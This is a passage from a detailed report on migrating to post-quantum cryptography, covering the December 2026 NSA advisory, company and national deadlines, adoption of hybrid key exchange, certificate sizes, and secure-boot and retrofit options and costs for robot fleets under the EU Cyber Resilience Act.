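Firmware signing starts earliest in the NSA's plan. LMS and XMSS were ready two years before the NSA published CNSA 2.0, so manufacturers didn't have to wait for ML-DSA. The EU roadmap also singles out firmware, with the goal of making quantum-safe software and firmware upgrades the default by the end of 2030.

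Australia has the earliest finishing date. A company that sells the same inspection robot to agencies in Canberra and London would have to design for 2030, even though its British customer could wait until 2035. NIST's dates formally bind only US federal agencies, but in practice they also affect products sold to other customers, because suppliers rarely keep a separate product line for the government. NIST (2026) also offers its report to technology providers as a resource for their own plans.

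None of this requires a private AI company to protect the weights it copies between its own data centres, unless the contractor rule applies to it. Most of these companies set their own migration dates.

### The companies' own targets

Google aims to finish its migration by 2029, according to Otto. In April 2026, Cloudflare, which carries traffic for millions of websites, set the same target year, with signatures included. Microsoft aims to finish its whole transition by 2033.

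Anthropic and OpenAI now have the earliest target dates. Both had expected to take several more years, but Johnson reports that on 5 December they said they aim to convert their own systems by mid-2027, and the critical ones before that. If they succeed, anyone who records their weights crossing a network from mid-2027 onward will need to break a post-quantum algorithm to read them.

The companies did not define what counts as their own systems. They could realistically migrate key exchange between data centres in six months, since that mostly takes new software and settings. Attestation is harder because the accelerators they already use have elliptic-curve identity keys burned into the silicon. The companies would have to replace the chips or leave those keys out of the target. Much of the hardware also belongs to cloud providers, whose own target dates are later.

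### The NSA advisory of 2 December 2026

In the press release that went with its advisory, NSA (2026) told owners, operators and vendors of National Security Systems to speed up their move at once. The advisory is not an order to banks, AI companies or makers of warehouse robots, though many of them read it as a warning. gHale lists its six actions, which come down to the following:

1. Find out where the organisation uses cryptography.
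2. Move TLS services to TLS 1.3 with approved settings.
3. Set up post-quantum certification authorities and roots of trust.
4. Replace certificates and code-signing keys.
5. Update software and firmware so that they can use post-quantum algorithms.
6. Sort out the systems that nobody can upgrade, and watch for weak cryptography that remains.

The second action comes early because the hybrid and ML-KEM key exchanges exist only for TLS 1.3, so a server that still runs TLS 1.2 can't use them.

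For robots, the fifth action has to come before the fourth. A robot whose software can't check an ML-DSA signature will reject a new ML-DSA certificate, and if its maker has already withdrawn the old one, the robot loses its connection. The maker has to update the whole fleet, which includes waiting for machines that have been switched off, before changing the certificates.

The press release also advises buyers to write CNSA 2.0 into contracts, prefer validated products, and choose equipment with enough memory and processing power for later algorithm changes. It warns about hardware roots of trust.

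Two other statements came out on the same day. In their joint statement about the undisclosed discoveries, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office asked industry to help upgrade the country's digital infrastructure quickly. In the two-sentence *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic, Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle support the guidance and promise to help others carry it out. The eight companies set no shared deadline and make no commitment that an outsider could check. Kovacs (2026), in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, reports that British and Australian agencies also joined the call.

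Several critics thought the advisory contained little that was new. Keenan Skelly, the security executive who had complained of an overreaction to the lattice paper, told gHale that the algorithms were the ones the NSA had already required, and that "what's new is the clock". *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026), from the US think tank R Street Institute, argues that the urgent headline doesn't fit the listed tasks, which take months or years. Some have to happen in sequence, since nobody can issue new certificates before setting up the authority that signs them. An agency that needed the advisory to start its inventory had already ignored the June order. The think tank also worries that the word "immediate" will push operators to install algorithms on equipment that can't handle them, which would cause outages.

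The critics are right that all six actions follow from rules the NSA had published years earlier, and the January date was not new either. But the shorter schedule is still a change, and Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptographer at Florida Atlantic University, called the warning "quite rare" in Paoletto (2026), *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. The experts in Geller (2026), *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly.

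Matishak and Martin report that the guidance suggests larger versions of older algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap for systems that can't yet upgrade. The threat from quantum computers is a weak explanation for this advice, because the longer key would multiply the work of an attacker using Shor's algorithm by only about three and a half. It would help more against a weakness that ordinary computers can exploit. But the NSA's previous suite already required RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so the suggestion may just repeat the old minimum.

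Britain's advice was calmer. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, asked organisations with sensitive data, critical systems or complicated dependencies to move faster, but recommended a "measured approach" for most other users. A robot maker with machines in power stations belongs in the first group.

### Key exchange

Cloudflare publishes the best ongoing measurement of hybrid key exchange because it handles a large part of the world's web traffic. In December 2025, about 52% of human requests to sites on its network used a hybrid of X25519 and ML-KEM-768, up from 29% at the start of that year. The share passed 60% in the spring of 2026.

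The share of servers that support hybrid key exchange is lower. Cloudflare's scan in the autumn of 2025 found support on about 39% of the 100,000 most popular domains, up from 28% six months earlier. F5 Labs, the research arm of a company that sells network equipment, scanned the top million sites in mid-2025 and found support on fewer than 9%. Both results can be true because traffic is concentrated. A handful of companies serve most of the popular sites, and when one of them turns on hybrid key exchange, thousands of sites get it without doing anything. Browsers changed just as abruptly. Chrome turned it on by default in 2024, and Apple's systems did so in 2025.

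A connection to a large site often has two parts, one from the browser to Cloudflare and one from Cloudflare to the customer's own server. In 2025 only a small minority of those servers supported hybrid key exchange, so an eavesdropper on the second part could still record traffic to decrypt later with a quantum computer, even though Cloudflare counts that traffic as protected in its headline figure.

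The figure also covers only people using browsers, so it excludes robots fetching updates. Robots depend on whichever TLS library their maker installed. OpenSSL, the most common, added ML-KEM in version 3.5, in April 2025. Ubuntu 24.04, the operating system for the Jazzy release of ROS 2, comes with OpenSSL 3.0. A program on such a robot that uses the system's library will therefore use elliptic curves to agree on keys, even if the update server supports the hybrid.

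Żarski and colleagues, using evidence up to the end of September 2026, conclude that organisations can move key exchange to post-quantum algorithms now at little cost. They list OpenSSH, OpenSSL and Java among the tools that already support these algorithms. Federal buyers also need validated equipment, and it wasn't clear how hybrid key exchange, which combines classical and post-quantum algorithms, could be validated. Ivezic reports that NIST's final report confirms a way to do this.

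Most of today's protected traffic would not meet the NSA's requirements, however. CNSA 2.0 requires ML-KEM-1024, while the hybrid key exchange in browsers uses ML-KEM-768. A supplier to both national security and commercial customers has to support both parameter sets. This is easy in software, but support is worth checking in any device with a fixed cryptographic chip.

### Certificates and other signatures

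The share of public web certificates with post-quantum signatures is close to zero. At the start of 2026, no certification authority that browsers trust was issuing them, because the rules that browser makers and authorities agree on did not yet allow it. The closest figure for private networks comes from Shachar Hirshberg, who runs the security company Artemis. He told gHale that 95% of the certificates his company sees at its customers use RSA-2048 and that none are post-quantum. His customers are not a random sample, but the lack of post-quantum certificates is unsurprising.

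Size is one reason. When a browser opens a connection to a public website, it usually receives five signatures and two public keys. The server signs the handshake, one authority signs the server's certificate, another signs that authority's certificate, and two public logs sign to confirm that they have recorded the server's certificate. On a 256-bit elliptic curve, these signatures and keys take less than 500 bytes. With ML-DSA-44 they take 14,724 bytes, and with ML-DSA-87, which the NSA requires, they take 28,319. A server normally sends about 14,600 bytes before it waits for a reply, so even the smaller version would often add a round trip to a new connection.

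Browser makers don't want to slow down the web to guard against a threat that hasn't arrived. Google said early in 2026 that Chrome had no immediate plan to accept ordinary certificates with post-quantum signatures. It is testing Merkle tree certificates with Cloudflare instead. An authority signs a batch of certificates, browsers fetch that signature in advance, and each website sends a short proof that its certificate is in the batch. The handshake then contains one signature, one public key and the proof, which total less than 5 kilobytes. Google planned to open a new list of trusted authorities for these certificates in 2027.

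Once that list exists, the public web could change quickly, because websites will replace all their certificates within a few months anyway. Public certificates issued since March 2026 are valid for at most 200 days, and the limit falls to 47 days in March 2029.

A robot maker doesn't need to wait for Google. It runs its own certification authority, its robots trust no other, and it controls the software at both ends of each connection. It also doesn't have to record its certificates in public logs. If the authority signs each robot's certificate directly, each side of a connection sends two signatures and one key, which total 6,152 bytes with ML-DSA-44. Private fleets could be ahead of the web here, and the main obstacle is the equipment that stores the signing keys.

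Certification authorities and firmware developers keep their signing keys in hardware security modules (HSMs), which need new firmware before they can sign with ML-DSA. If the customer is a federal agency or one of its suppliers, an accredited laboratory must then test the new version and NIST must approve it under FIPS 140-3. The agency therefore has to wait for its robot supplier, which is waiting for the HSM maker, which is waiting for the laboratory and NIST. R Street Institute, relying on a consultancy's count, says 16 post-quantum implementations have a FIPS 140-3 certificate as of September 2026, and sees no sign that the process is getting faster. NIST had also long planned to retire certificates under the older FIPS 140-2 that month, which led makers of every kind of cryptographic product to seek new certificates at the same time.

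The White House order gives NIST until 19 December 2026 to speed up the validation process. Buyers for National Security Systems will face the shortage first, because the new purchasing rule begins on 1 January 2027 and the NSA tells them to prefer validated products.

Companies are also under less pressure to migrate signatures. Each server a company converts to hybrid key exchange protects its new connections immediately. A post-quantum signature protects nothing until devices stop accepting the old kind, so the company has to finish the entire migration before it gets any benefit. *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) describes 2031, the order's date for signatures, as the deadline agencies are planning around. An agency that has to wait for HSMs, then authorities, then devices has about five years for all three.

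### Industrial equipment

No published survey shows how many robots use post-quantum cryptography. The nearest evidence comes from industrial equipment, much of which uses no cryptography at all.

In 2022, researchers at RWTH Aachen University in Germany and their colleagues scanned the internet for devices using any of ten industrial protocols. Only 6.5% of the hosts they found used TLS. The share was 0.4% for older protocols such as Modbus, which many factory controllers use, and 7.2% for newer ones. Of the hosts that used TLS, 42% had security problems such as missing access control.

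An earlier scan by the same university, in 2020, examined OPC UA, a protocol with built-in security that factories use to connect machines from different makers, including robots. It found configuration problems on 92% of the servers. About a quarter had security switched off, about a quarter used outdated cryptography, and several hundred devices shared a single certificate. Anyone who stole that certificate's private key could impersonate any of those devices without a quantum computer.

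These scans cover only devices reachable from the public internet. Careful factories keep their machines off it, so the average device is probably better protected than those scanned. The scans are also several years old. But most of the owners had not turned on protection that the protocol already offered, which is a much simpler change than moving to post-quantum cryptography.

Post-quantum work in industry is still mostly at the pilot stage. Żarski and colleagues reviewed connected devices, healthcare, civil engineering and defence, using cases from the EU-funded project Q-FENCE. They could report only planned functions for the project's pilots, not finished evaluations. They ran their own speed tests on a desktop processor and warn that the results don't show that small devices can handle post-quantum cryptography. They found that authentication and slow links cause the most difficulty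 in these sectors, and a robot's command link often involves both.

Chris Hickman of Keyfactor, which sells certificate management, told Otto that critical infrastructure and other organisations without the staff or budget to move quickly will have the most difficulty. He has a commercial interest in the migration, but the Aachen scans support his claim.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act may do more than any post-quantum deadline to change the equipment itself. From December 2027, it will require makers of connected products, including most robots, to supply security updates and protect data with state-of-the-art methods. The Act does not name post-quantum algorithms, but a maker that has to redesign its update system by then could add ML-DSA or a hash-based signature at the same time, for much less than changing the system again before 2030 would cost.

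## Changing cryptography in robots already in use

A robot maker can add ML-KEM to its update servers in a few weeks, but the robots it has already sold may be unable to accept the change. Security engineers say such robots lack crypto-agility, the ability to replace a system's algorithms and keys without replacing or stopping the system.

Replacing earlier cryptographic algorithms took longer than most robots last. AES became the US encryption standard in 2001, but NIST did not disallow Triple DES, the stopgap before it, until 2024. Researchers found in 2005 that the hash function SHA-1 was weaker than its designers intended, and NIST wants it phased out by the end of 2030. *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility*, a NIST white paper (Barker, Chen and colleagues, 2025), explains that developers often built algorithms into products in ways that made them hard to change. If a single device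 can't change, everything that has to communicate with it must also keep supporting the old algorithm.

### What an agile robot needs

A protocol needs a name or number for each algorithm so that both ends know which one is in use. Without these identifiers, adding an algorithm requires a new version of the whole protocol. DDS Security has names for its algorithms but none yet for post-quantum ones. MAVLink 2, the drone protocol, has one fixed way to compute its authentication tag and no field for naming another. The fixed method is not a weakness against a CRQC, since the tag uses a symmetric key, but it would make a longer tag hard to introduce.

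Two machines that support several algorithms have to choose one, and an attacker between them may try to make them choose the weakest. A protocol can prevent this "downgrade" by authenticating the negotiation, as TLS 1.3 does. The surest defence is to switch the old algorithm off, but the owner of a typical fleet doesn't know which robots still need it. Barker and colleagues want software to report when devices have moved to the new algorithm, because administrators tend to leave the old one on for fear of cutting someone off.

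Keys have to be replaceable too. Other machines stop accepting a certificate's key once the certificate expires, but the key fingerprint in a robot's boot chip doesn't expire, and many robots have no way to change it.

New algorithms also need spare memory and processing power, which Barker and colleagues call the most difficult challenge. A program that reserves 72 bytes for an elliptic-curve signature can't receive an ML-DSA-44 signature of 2,420 bytes until someone rewrites it. On many embedded computers, the maker fixes the list of algorithms when it compiles the operating system, and the computer can't load others later.

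### The part that nobody can update

Take a robot whose chip checks a signature on the 256-bit curve P-256 each time it starts. Its maker wants to move to ML-DSA in 2030, and would proceed roughly as follows:

1. The maker writes a new update program that contains code for checking ML-DSA signatures and the maker's ML-DSA public key. It signs this release with the old P-256 key, because the robot can't check anything else.
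2. The robot checks the old signature, installs the release and restarts.
3. The chip's permanent boot code checks the bootloader, again with P-256. Nobody can rewrite this code, so every future bootloader still needs a P-256 signature.
4. A later release removes the old key from the update program. It also raises the minimum version number, so that the robot refuses earlier releases that would trust the old key again.

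The first release has to reach the robot before a CRQC exists. After that, anyone with a CRQC could sign a similar release containing a different public key, and the robot could not distinguish it from the maker's.

Even if the upgrade goes to plan, the boot code will still trust P-256 in 2039. To exploit this, an attacker would have to write a forged bootloader into the robot's storage, either through physical access or by first taking over its operating system. That is much harder than sending a forged update to every robot at once, so the upgrade is worth doing. But a forged bootloader would remain after the operating system was reinstalled, and the owner might have to replace the computer to be sure of removing it.

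This is the problem behind the NSA's December warning about firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust. The agency added that buying equipment without quantum-resistant protection could lead to costly hardware replacement. In an earlier slide presentation, it said a hardware root of trust has to stay secure for the life of the hardware, which can mean a lead time of a decade for many systems. Barker and colleagues reach the same conclusion about boot code that can't be changed, and advise designers to choose the most conservative algorithm available.

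The deadline for the first release may not depend on quantum computers alone. Petersson (2026), in *Are Your Hardware Keys Still Safe?*, reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier said a reliable source told him P-256 was broken. Schneier did not know the details, and nobody has publicly confirmed the claim. If it is true, whoever knows the method could already forge the release in step 1. Petersson advises treating P-256 as suspect and following a plan to migrate, without panic.

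The maker's own equipment can also undermine a new root of trust. Poschmann's *Q Safe Secure Boot*, a presentation from the post-quantum security company PQShield, points out that elliptic curves still protect the connection to the hardware module that signs software, and the backups of its keys. If a maker copies an ML-DSA signing key to a backup module over such a link, an eavesdropper could record the encrypted transfer and later decrypt it with a CRQC. This "harvest now, decrypt later" attack would expose a signing key that every robot trusts for life. LMS keys avoid this risk because NIST's rules don't allow them to be copied.

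### What current robot computers check at startup

NVIDIA's Jetson modules, the main computer in many new robots, show how much changing a robot's cryptography depends on its chip. The table also includes two other kinds of processor found in connected machines.

| Computer | Signatures the boot code can check | Post-quantum secure boot |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Jetson Orin | RSA-3072, P-256, P-521, XMSS | Yes, with XMSS, if the maker chose it before locking the chip |
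| NVIDIA Jetson Thor | RSA-3072, P-256, P-521 | Not at present |
| NXP i.MX 95 | RSA, elliptic curves, ML-DSA | Yes, with an option to check an elliptic-curve and an ML-DSA signature together |
| Espressif ESP32 family | RSA-3072 or elliptic curves, depending on the chip | Research prototype that adds ML-DSA |

The older Orin is ahead of the newer Thor in support for XMSS, a quantum-resistant signature algorithm, according to NVIDIA's *Security Keys List*. A robot's maker stores its boot security settings in fuses that can be set only once. On Orin, one of these settings selects the signature algorithm, so a robot that left the factory with P-256 can't move to XMSS even though its chip supports it. If the maker never turned on secure boot, the robot will start any software, but a technician with a USB cable could still turn on secure boot with an XMSS key.

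NVIDIA's *Secure Boot* guide describes XMSS as "currently not supported" on Thor, but it includes commands for creating XMSS keys and listing them for the chip. Thor's permanent code may already contain an XMSS routine that NVIDIA has not turned on. If it doesn't, no update can add one. A company choosing a computer for a robot meant to last 12 years should ask NVIDIA to confirm in writing whether the routine is there.

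Thor also has 16 slots for boot keys, and the maker can cancel 15 of them later. The fuses hold a single hash that covers all 16 keys, so every key must exist when the maker sets the fuses. Any of the 16 can sign a boot image, so if NVIDIA enables XMSS, a maker that wants to use it would have to put an XMSS key in the slot that can't be cancelled and cancel all the elliptic-curve keys before a CRQC exists. The maker must also enable cancellation when it sets the fuses, and NVIDIA's basic example leaves it off.

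Spare elliptic-curve keys offer only a small advantage against a cryptographically relevant quantum computer. The chip and its software contain only hashes of the unused public keys, so a quantum computer cannot derive a spare private key until the maker first signs with it and reveals the public key. After the key in use is broken, the maker could sign one emergency release with a spare key, and an attacker with a slow quantum computer would then need days to derive that spare's private key.

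Once the bootloader is running, the robot checks the operating system with a different set of keys from the ones in the fuses. The maker can replace these keys in software, but NVIDIA doesn't list a post-quantum algorithm for them. NVIDIA also warns makers to change the default keys that sign certain updates. Those keys come with its development software, so if a maker leaves them in place, an attacker could sign an update without a quantum computer.

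NVIDIA's XMSS tool saves the private key as an ordinary file, so a robot maker that relied on it would not meet NIST's rule that such keys stay inside hardware.

NXP's support for ML-DSA is the most useful of the four for buyers who want a general-purpose algorithm. NXP's *Secure Boot with i.MX 95 SPSDK (Japanese Blog)* demonstrates a boot that checks both signatures. Espressif's *Hybrid Secure Boot with Post-Quantum Verification on ESP32-Class Targets* (2026) shows a similar design on much cheaper chips, but only as a prototype.

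Makers can also add a separate security chip. Industry EMEA's *Hardware Security Integration for Autonomous Physical Artificial Intelligence Systems* describes an Infineon module for Thor robots, with ML-KEM and ML-DSA on its roadmap. Such a module can store keys and report which software a robot started, but it doesn't change the signature that Thor's own boot code checks.

### Small processors and control loops

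A robot arm may have a main computer and half a dozen small processors, one for each joint. Chhetri, Dhakal and Gautam (2026), in *Benchmarking NIST-Standardised ML-KEM and ML-DSA on ARM Cortex-M0+*, measured the new algorithms on the RP2040, a 125 MHz chip that costs about a dollar. A complete ML-KEM-512 key exchange took 35.7 milliseconds, 17 times faster than an elliptic-curve exchange with a common software library. Chhetri and colleagues warn that this compares two pieces of software, not the algorithms themselves. Still, key exchange is clearly not what prevents small processors from migrating to the new algorithms.

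Signing is harder to accommodate because it can take many attempts. Each ML-DSA-44 attempt has about a 24% chance of succeeding, so about one signature in a hundred needs more than 17 attempts. Among 10,000 signatures, the slowest 1% took at least 584 milliseconds, and the slowest took 1,157 milliseconds. A joint processor that stopped to sign would miss dozens or hundreds of a legged robot's balance corrections. Letting the control program interrupt the signing avoids this, but the signature then takes even longer. The simplest solution is to sign only during startup, before the robot stands up.

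Most robot parts only have to verify signatures, which involves no repeated attempts. The table combines the measurements with estimates. The ML-DSA verification estimate doubles the figure of about 2 million clock cycles for the larger Cortex-M4 processor, because Chhetri and colleagues found the RP2040's type of processor about half as fast. The LMS estimate multiplies the number of hash steps by an assumed 5,000 clock cycles per step in software.

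| Operation at 125 MHz | Time | Working memory | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM-512 key exchange | 35.7 ms | Not compared here | Measured |
| ML-DSA-44 signing, slowest 1% | 584 ms or more | Under 7 KB in a compact version | Time measured; memory from a version that predates the standard |
| ML-DSA-44 verification | About 32 ms | Under 3 KB in a compact, slower version | Time estimated; memory from a version that predates the standard |
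| LMS verification, 1,452-byte signature | About 180 ms | Under 1 KB | Calculated from about 4,500 hash steps |
| LMS verification, 2,508-byte signature | About 23 ms | Under 1 KB | Calculated from about 560 hash steps |

A chip with a built-in SHA-256 circuit that takes 100 cycles per step would verify the smaller LMS signature in about 4 milliseconds. LMS is practical even without the circuit. The chip already has to hash the firmware, which would take about 160 milliseconds for a 256-kilobyte file. The slower LMS check would roughly double that delay, which happens only at startup.

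Memory is a bigger obstacle on the smallest chips. The RP2040 has 264 kilobytes, but some sensors and motor controllers have around 10. The compact ML-DSA verifier would fit in 10 kilobytes, but ordinary reference code needs tens of kilobytes. A manufacturer may therefore have to write and test special code for a joint processor that went on sale ten years earlier.

### Safety approval, absent robots and closed vendors

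An assessor approves an industrial robot's safety functions, such as its emergency stop and its speed limit near people, together with the specific software they run on. Under IEC 61508, the main international standard for such systems, a maker that changes the software must analyse the effect on safety and repeat any tests the change could affect. If the safety functions run on a separate controller, the maker can change the cryptography on the main computer and show that the controller is unaffected. But the controller has its own firmware and update key, and replacing that key means changing approved code. Barker and colleagues cite certification as one reason embedded systems often can't load new cryptographic modules.

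Under the EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation, anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a robot, including its owner, takes on a manufacturer's legal responsibility for it. A modification is substantial only if the original maker didn't plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk. Replacing a certificate would not normally qualify, but adding a device that delays the stop command might.

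Robots can also miss the update because they are switched off or offline. If a maker sends the first release to 200 robots and 190 install it within a month, the other ten might be in storage, at a repair shop or working at a site with no internet connection. A technician can still update them after a CRQC exists if the file comes directly from the maker on a disk, because the technician then relies on the file's origin instead of the old signature. The robots must stay offline until they are updated.

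A mobile robot with a mechanical arm may contain a base, an arm, a laser scanner and a computer from four different companies, each with its own update key. Upgrading only three of these parts leaves the fourth open to forged updates. Barker and colleagues recommend that suppliers list the cryptography in each product, which would at least help the owner find the parts that need upgrading.

If one of the companies has closed, its key may be lost or in the hands of whoever bought its assets. Without that key, the owner can't install a new verifier on the company's part, which accepts only updates signed with it. Keenan Skelly, the security executive quoted earlier, told gHale that buyers should ask every vendor in writing for its post-quantum plans and treat the lack of a plan as an answer. Buyers of expensive robots could also require the vendor to deposit its source code and signing keys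 with a third party, who would release them if the vendor closed.

### One fleet from 2027 to 2039

A warehouse company that buys 200 robots in 2027 and keeps them for 12 years will retire them in 2039. Twelve years is within the 10 to 15 years that Żarski and colleagues give as the service life of connected devices.

No forecast gives a figure for 2039, so these are estimates. A straight line between the ten-year and fifteen-year averages of Mosca and Piani's experts, counted from 2025, gives 46–66%. The same method applied to Gershteyn and Alber's model gives about 27%.

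The chance that the fleet will still be in use when a cryptographically relevant quantum computer exists is between one in four and two in three. Even the low figure is large for a choice that nobody can reverse. The company would probably not accept the same chance of the brakes becoming unsafe before the robots were retired.

The risk falls considerably if the maker replaces the update keys in 2029, because the old keys would then be exposed to a CRQC for only two years, plus the time the last robots take to install the release. Only the boot keys would remain exposed until 2039. A robot with an LMS or XMSS key in its boot chip would have neither problem.

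### Options for old robots and their costs

The costs below assume that each robot cost $40,000, a small protective computer costs $300 to install, and a replacement main computer costs $2,000. Real prices vary widely, but the options differ enough in cost that the comparison still holds.

| Option | What it protects | What stays exposed | Cost for 200 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two signatures at boot | Startup, if either algorithm holds | Little, if the chip requires both | Available only when choosing the chip |
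| Spare key slots | Startup after a key is stolen | Everything, if all the keys are elliptic-curve | Available only when choosing the chip |
| Gateway on each robot | Commands, data and incoming updates | Boot keys; anyone who can reach past the gateway | About $60,000 |
| Pre-shared keys | Commands and data | Boot keys; usually updates | About 67 hours of work |
| New main computer | Startup, updates and links of that computer | Joint controllers and other parts | About $400,000, plus safety approval |
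| Retirement in 2035 | Everything | Nothing on the old robots | About $2.7 million in lost use |

Checking two signatures at boot protects against a flaw in one algorithm, but a chip that checks P-256 and ML-DSA will depend on structured lattices alone once a quantum computer can break P-256. Checking ML-DSA and LMS would still protect the chip if either structured lattices or the LMS software failed. LMS alone is nearly as good and needs less permanent code.

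For robots already in service, the most useful retrofit is a gateway, which Barker and colleagues describe as a device that sits between an old system and the network and handles the system's cryptography. A small computer attached to the robot can connect to the operator using ML-KEM and ML-DSA, then pass each command to the robot over a short cable. *A Non-Invasive Cloud-Based Migration Strategy for Post-Quantum Cybersecurity in Smart HVAC Systems* (2026), which applies the retrofit approach to heating and cooling equipment, cites measurements showing that a Raspberry Pi 4B completes the operations of both algorithms in under a millisecond, which leaves ample time for steering a robot.

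A gateway can also check updates without help from the robot's maker, even if the maker never adopts post-quantum signatures. The owner downloads each update over a protected connection, tests it on one robot and signs it with their own ML-DSA key. The gateway then passes on only files with that signature. But an attacker can bypass the gateway by another route, such as the robot's Bluetooth radio or a service port, so the owner has to turn those off. The robot also stops if the gateway fails, so safety signals should travel on a separate path.

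Adding symmetric keys costs less. Żarski and colleagues suggest installing them at the factory for links between devices, but an owner can also install them later. WireGuard, a widely used program for encrypted connections, can combine a 256-bit pre-shared key with its elliptic-curve key exchange, so an attacker who breaks the elliptic-curve exchange still can't read the traffic. Installing a different key on each robot takes perhaps 20 minutes per robot, and a thief who steals one robot learns only that robot's key. The company then has to guard a list of all the keys and visit every new robot to install one, so this method suits 200 warehouse robots better than 200,000 vacuum cleaners.

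Replacing the main computer makes sense when it is on a removable module, such as a Jetson. This is the cheapest way to get a new boot key, at about a twentieth of the robot's price. But the new module has to run the robot's existing software, and someone has to repeat the safety analysis.

Retiring the robots early is the most expensive choice. If a CRQC forced the company to replace its robots in 2035, the company would lose four of their twelve years of service, worth about $13,300 per robot. With Gershteyn and Alber's one-in-six chance of a CRQC by 2035, avoiding that loss is worth at least $2,200 per robot in 2027, before discounting. A chip with a post-quantum boot key would almost certainly cost less than that.

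### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to handle vulnerabilities and provide security updates throughout a support period for products that reach the EU market from 11 December 2027. The period must reflect how long people can expect to use the product, and must be at least five years unless the product's expected life is shorter. A manufacturer whose robots are expected to last 12 years will therefore find it hard to justify a five-year support period. Each update must remain available for at least ten years after its release, or until the support period ends if that is later.

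The Act also requires manufacturers to protect commands and programs against unauthorised changes and to distribute updates securely. It names no algorithms, but manufacturers have to assess the security risks over the time they expect the product to be in use. For a robot sold in 2028 with a permanent elliptic-curve boot key, an obvious risk is that a quantum computer could break the key. It is unclear whether regulators will treat such a key as a breach, and the supporting technical standards will probably matter more than the Act's text.

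Robots that reach the market before 11 December 2027 fall outside most of these requirements unless someone substantially modifies them, and a security update normally doesn't count as a substantial modification. If the company takes delivery of its warehouse fleet in the summer of 2027, it will have to negotiate for 12 years of updates itself. Waiting until January 2028 would give it a legal right to a support period that reflects the robots' expected life.

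The Act offers less help when a manufacturer closes. The company has to inform the authorities and, as far as possible, its customers before it stops operating, but it doesn't have to hand over its signing keys. Owners would know that updates were ending, but the Act wouldn't give them a way to make their own.

### Does agility create new weaknesses?

Barker and colleagues acknowledge that crypto-agility complicates systems. Each extra algorithm adds code that may contain mistakes, and unused options receive little testing. If designers don't protect the negotiation of algorithms, an attacker may be able to force the use of a weaker one. Replaceable roots of trust are a particular concern, because a feature that lets the maker install a new root could let an attacker do the same. On this view, a robot with one good algorithm and no alternatives is safer than one with six algorithms.

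The objection applies to a robot with six algorithms, but it is a weak argument for having only one. A robot that relied only on HAWK, the signature scheme its designers withdrew in July, would now need a new algorithm and an update system able to deliver it. CIRG recommends systems that let owners replace individual schemes quickly.

Robot makers can get most of the benefit of cryptographic agility with two algorithms. The boot chip needs no agility if it holds a hash-based key, the kind least likely to need replacing. The update program can use ML-DSA for ordinary releases and accept a new root key only if it is signed with a hash-based key that the maker keeps offline. An attacker who broke lattice-based signatures such as ML-DSA could then forge a release but not a new root key. A forged release would still be serious, so makers that can accept the extra signature size should require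 both ML-DSA and hash-based signatures on every release.

A backup algorithm might sit idle for ten years and then fail when it is needed. Some embedded systems already test their cryptographic functions each time they start, and robots could test the backup the same way. These tests can't show whether 200 robots in the field would accept a new key. A maker can find that out by replacing a key in the fleet's first year, while the old algorithm still works and a mistake would require only a repair visit.
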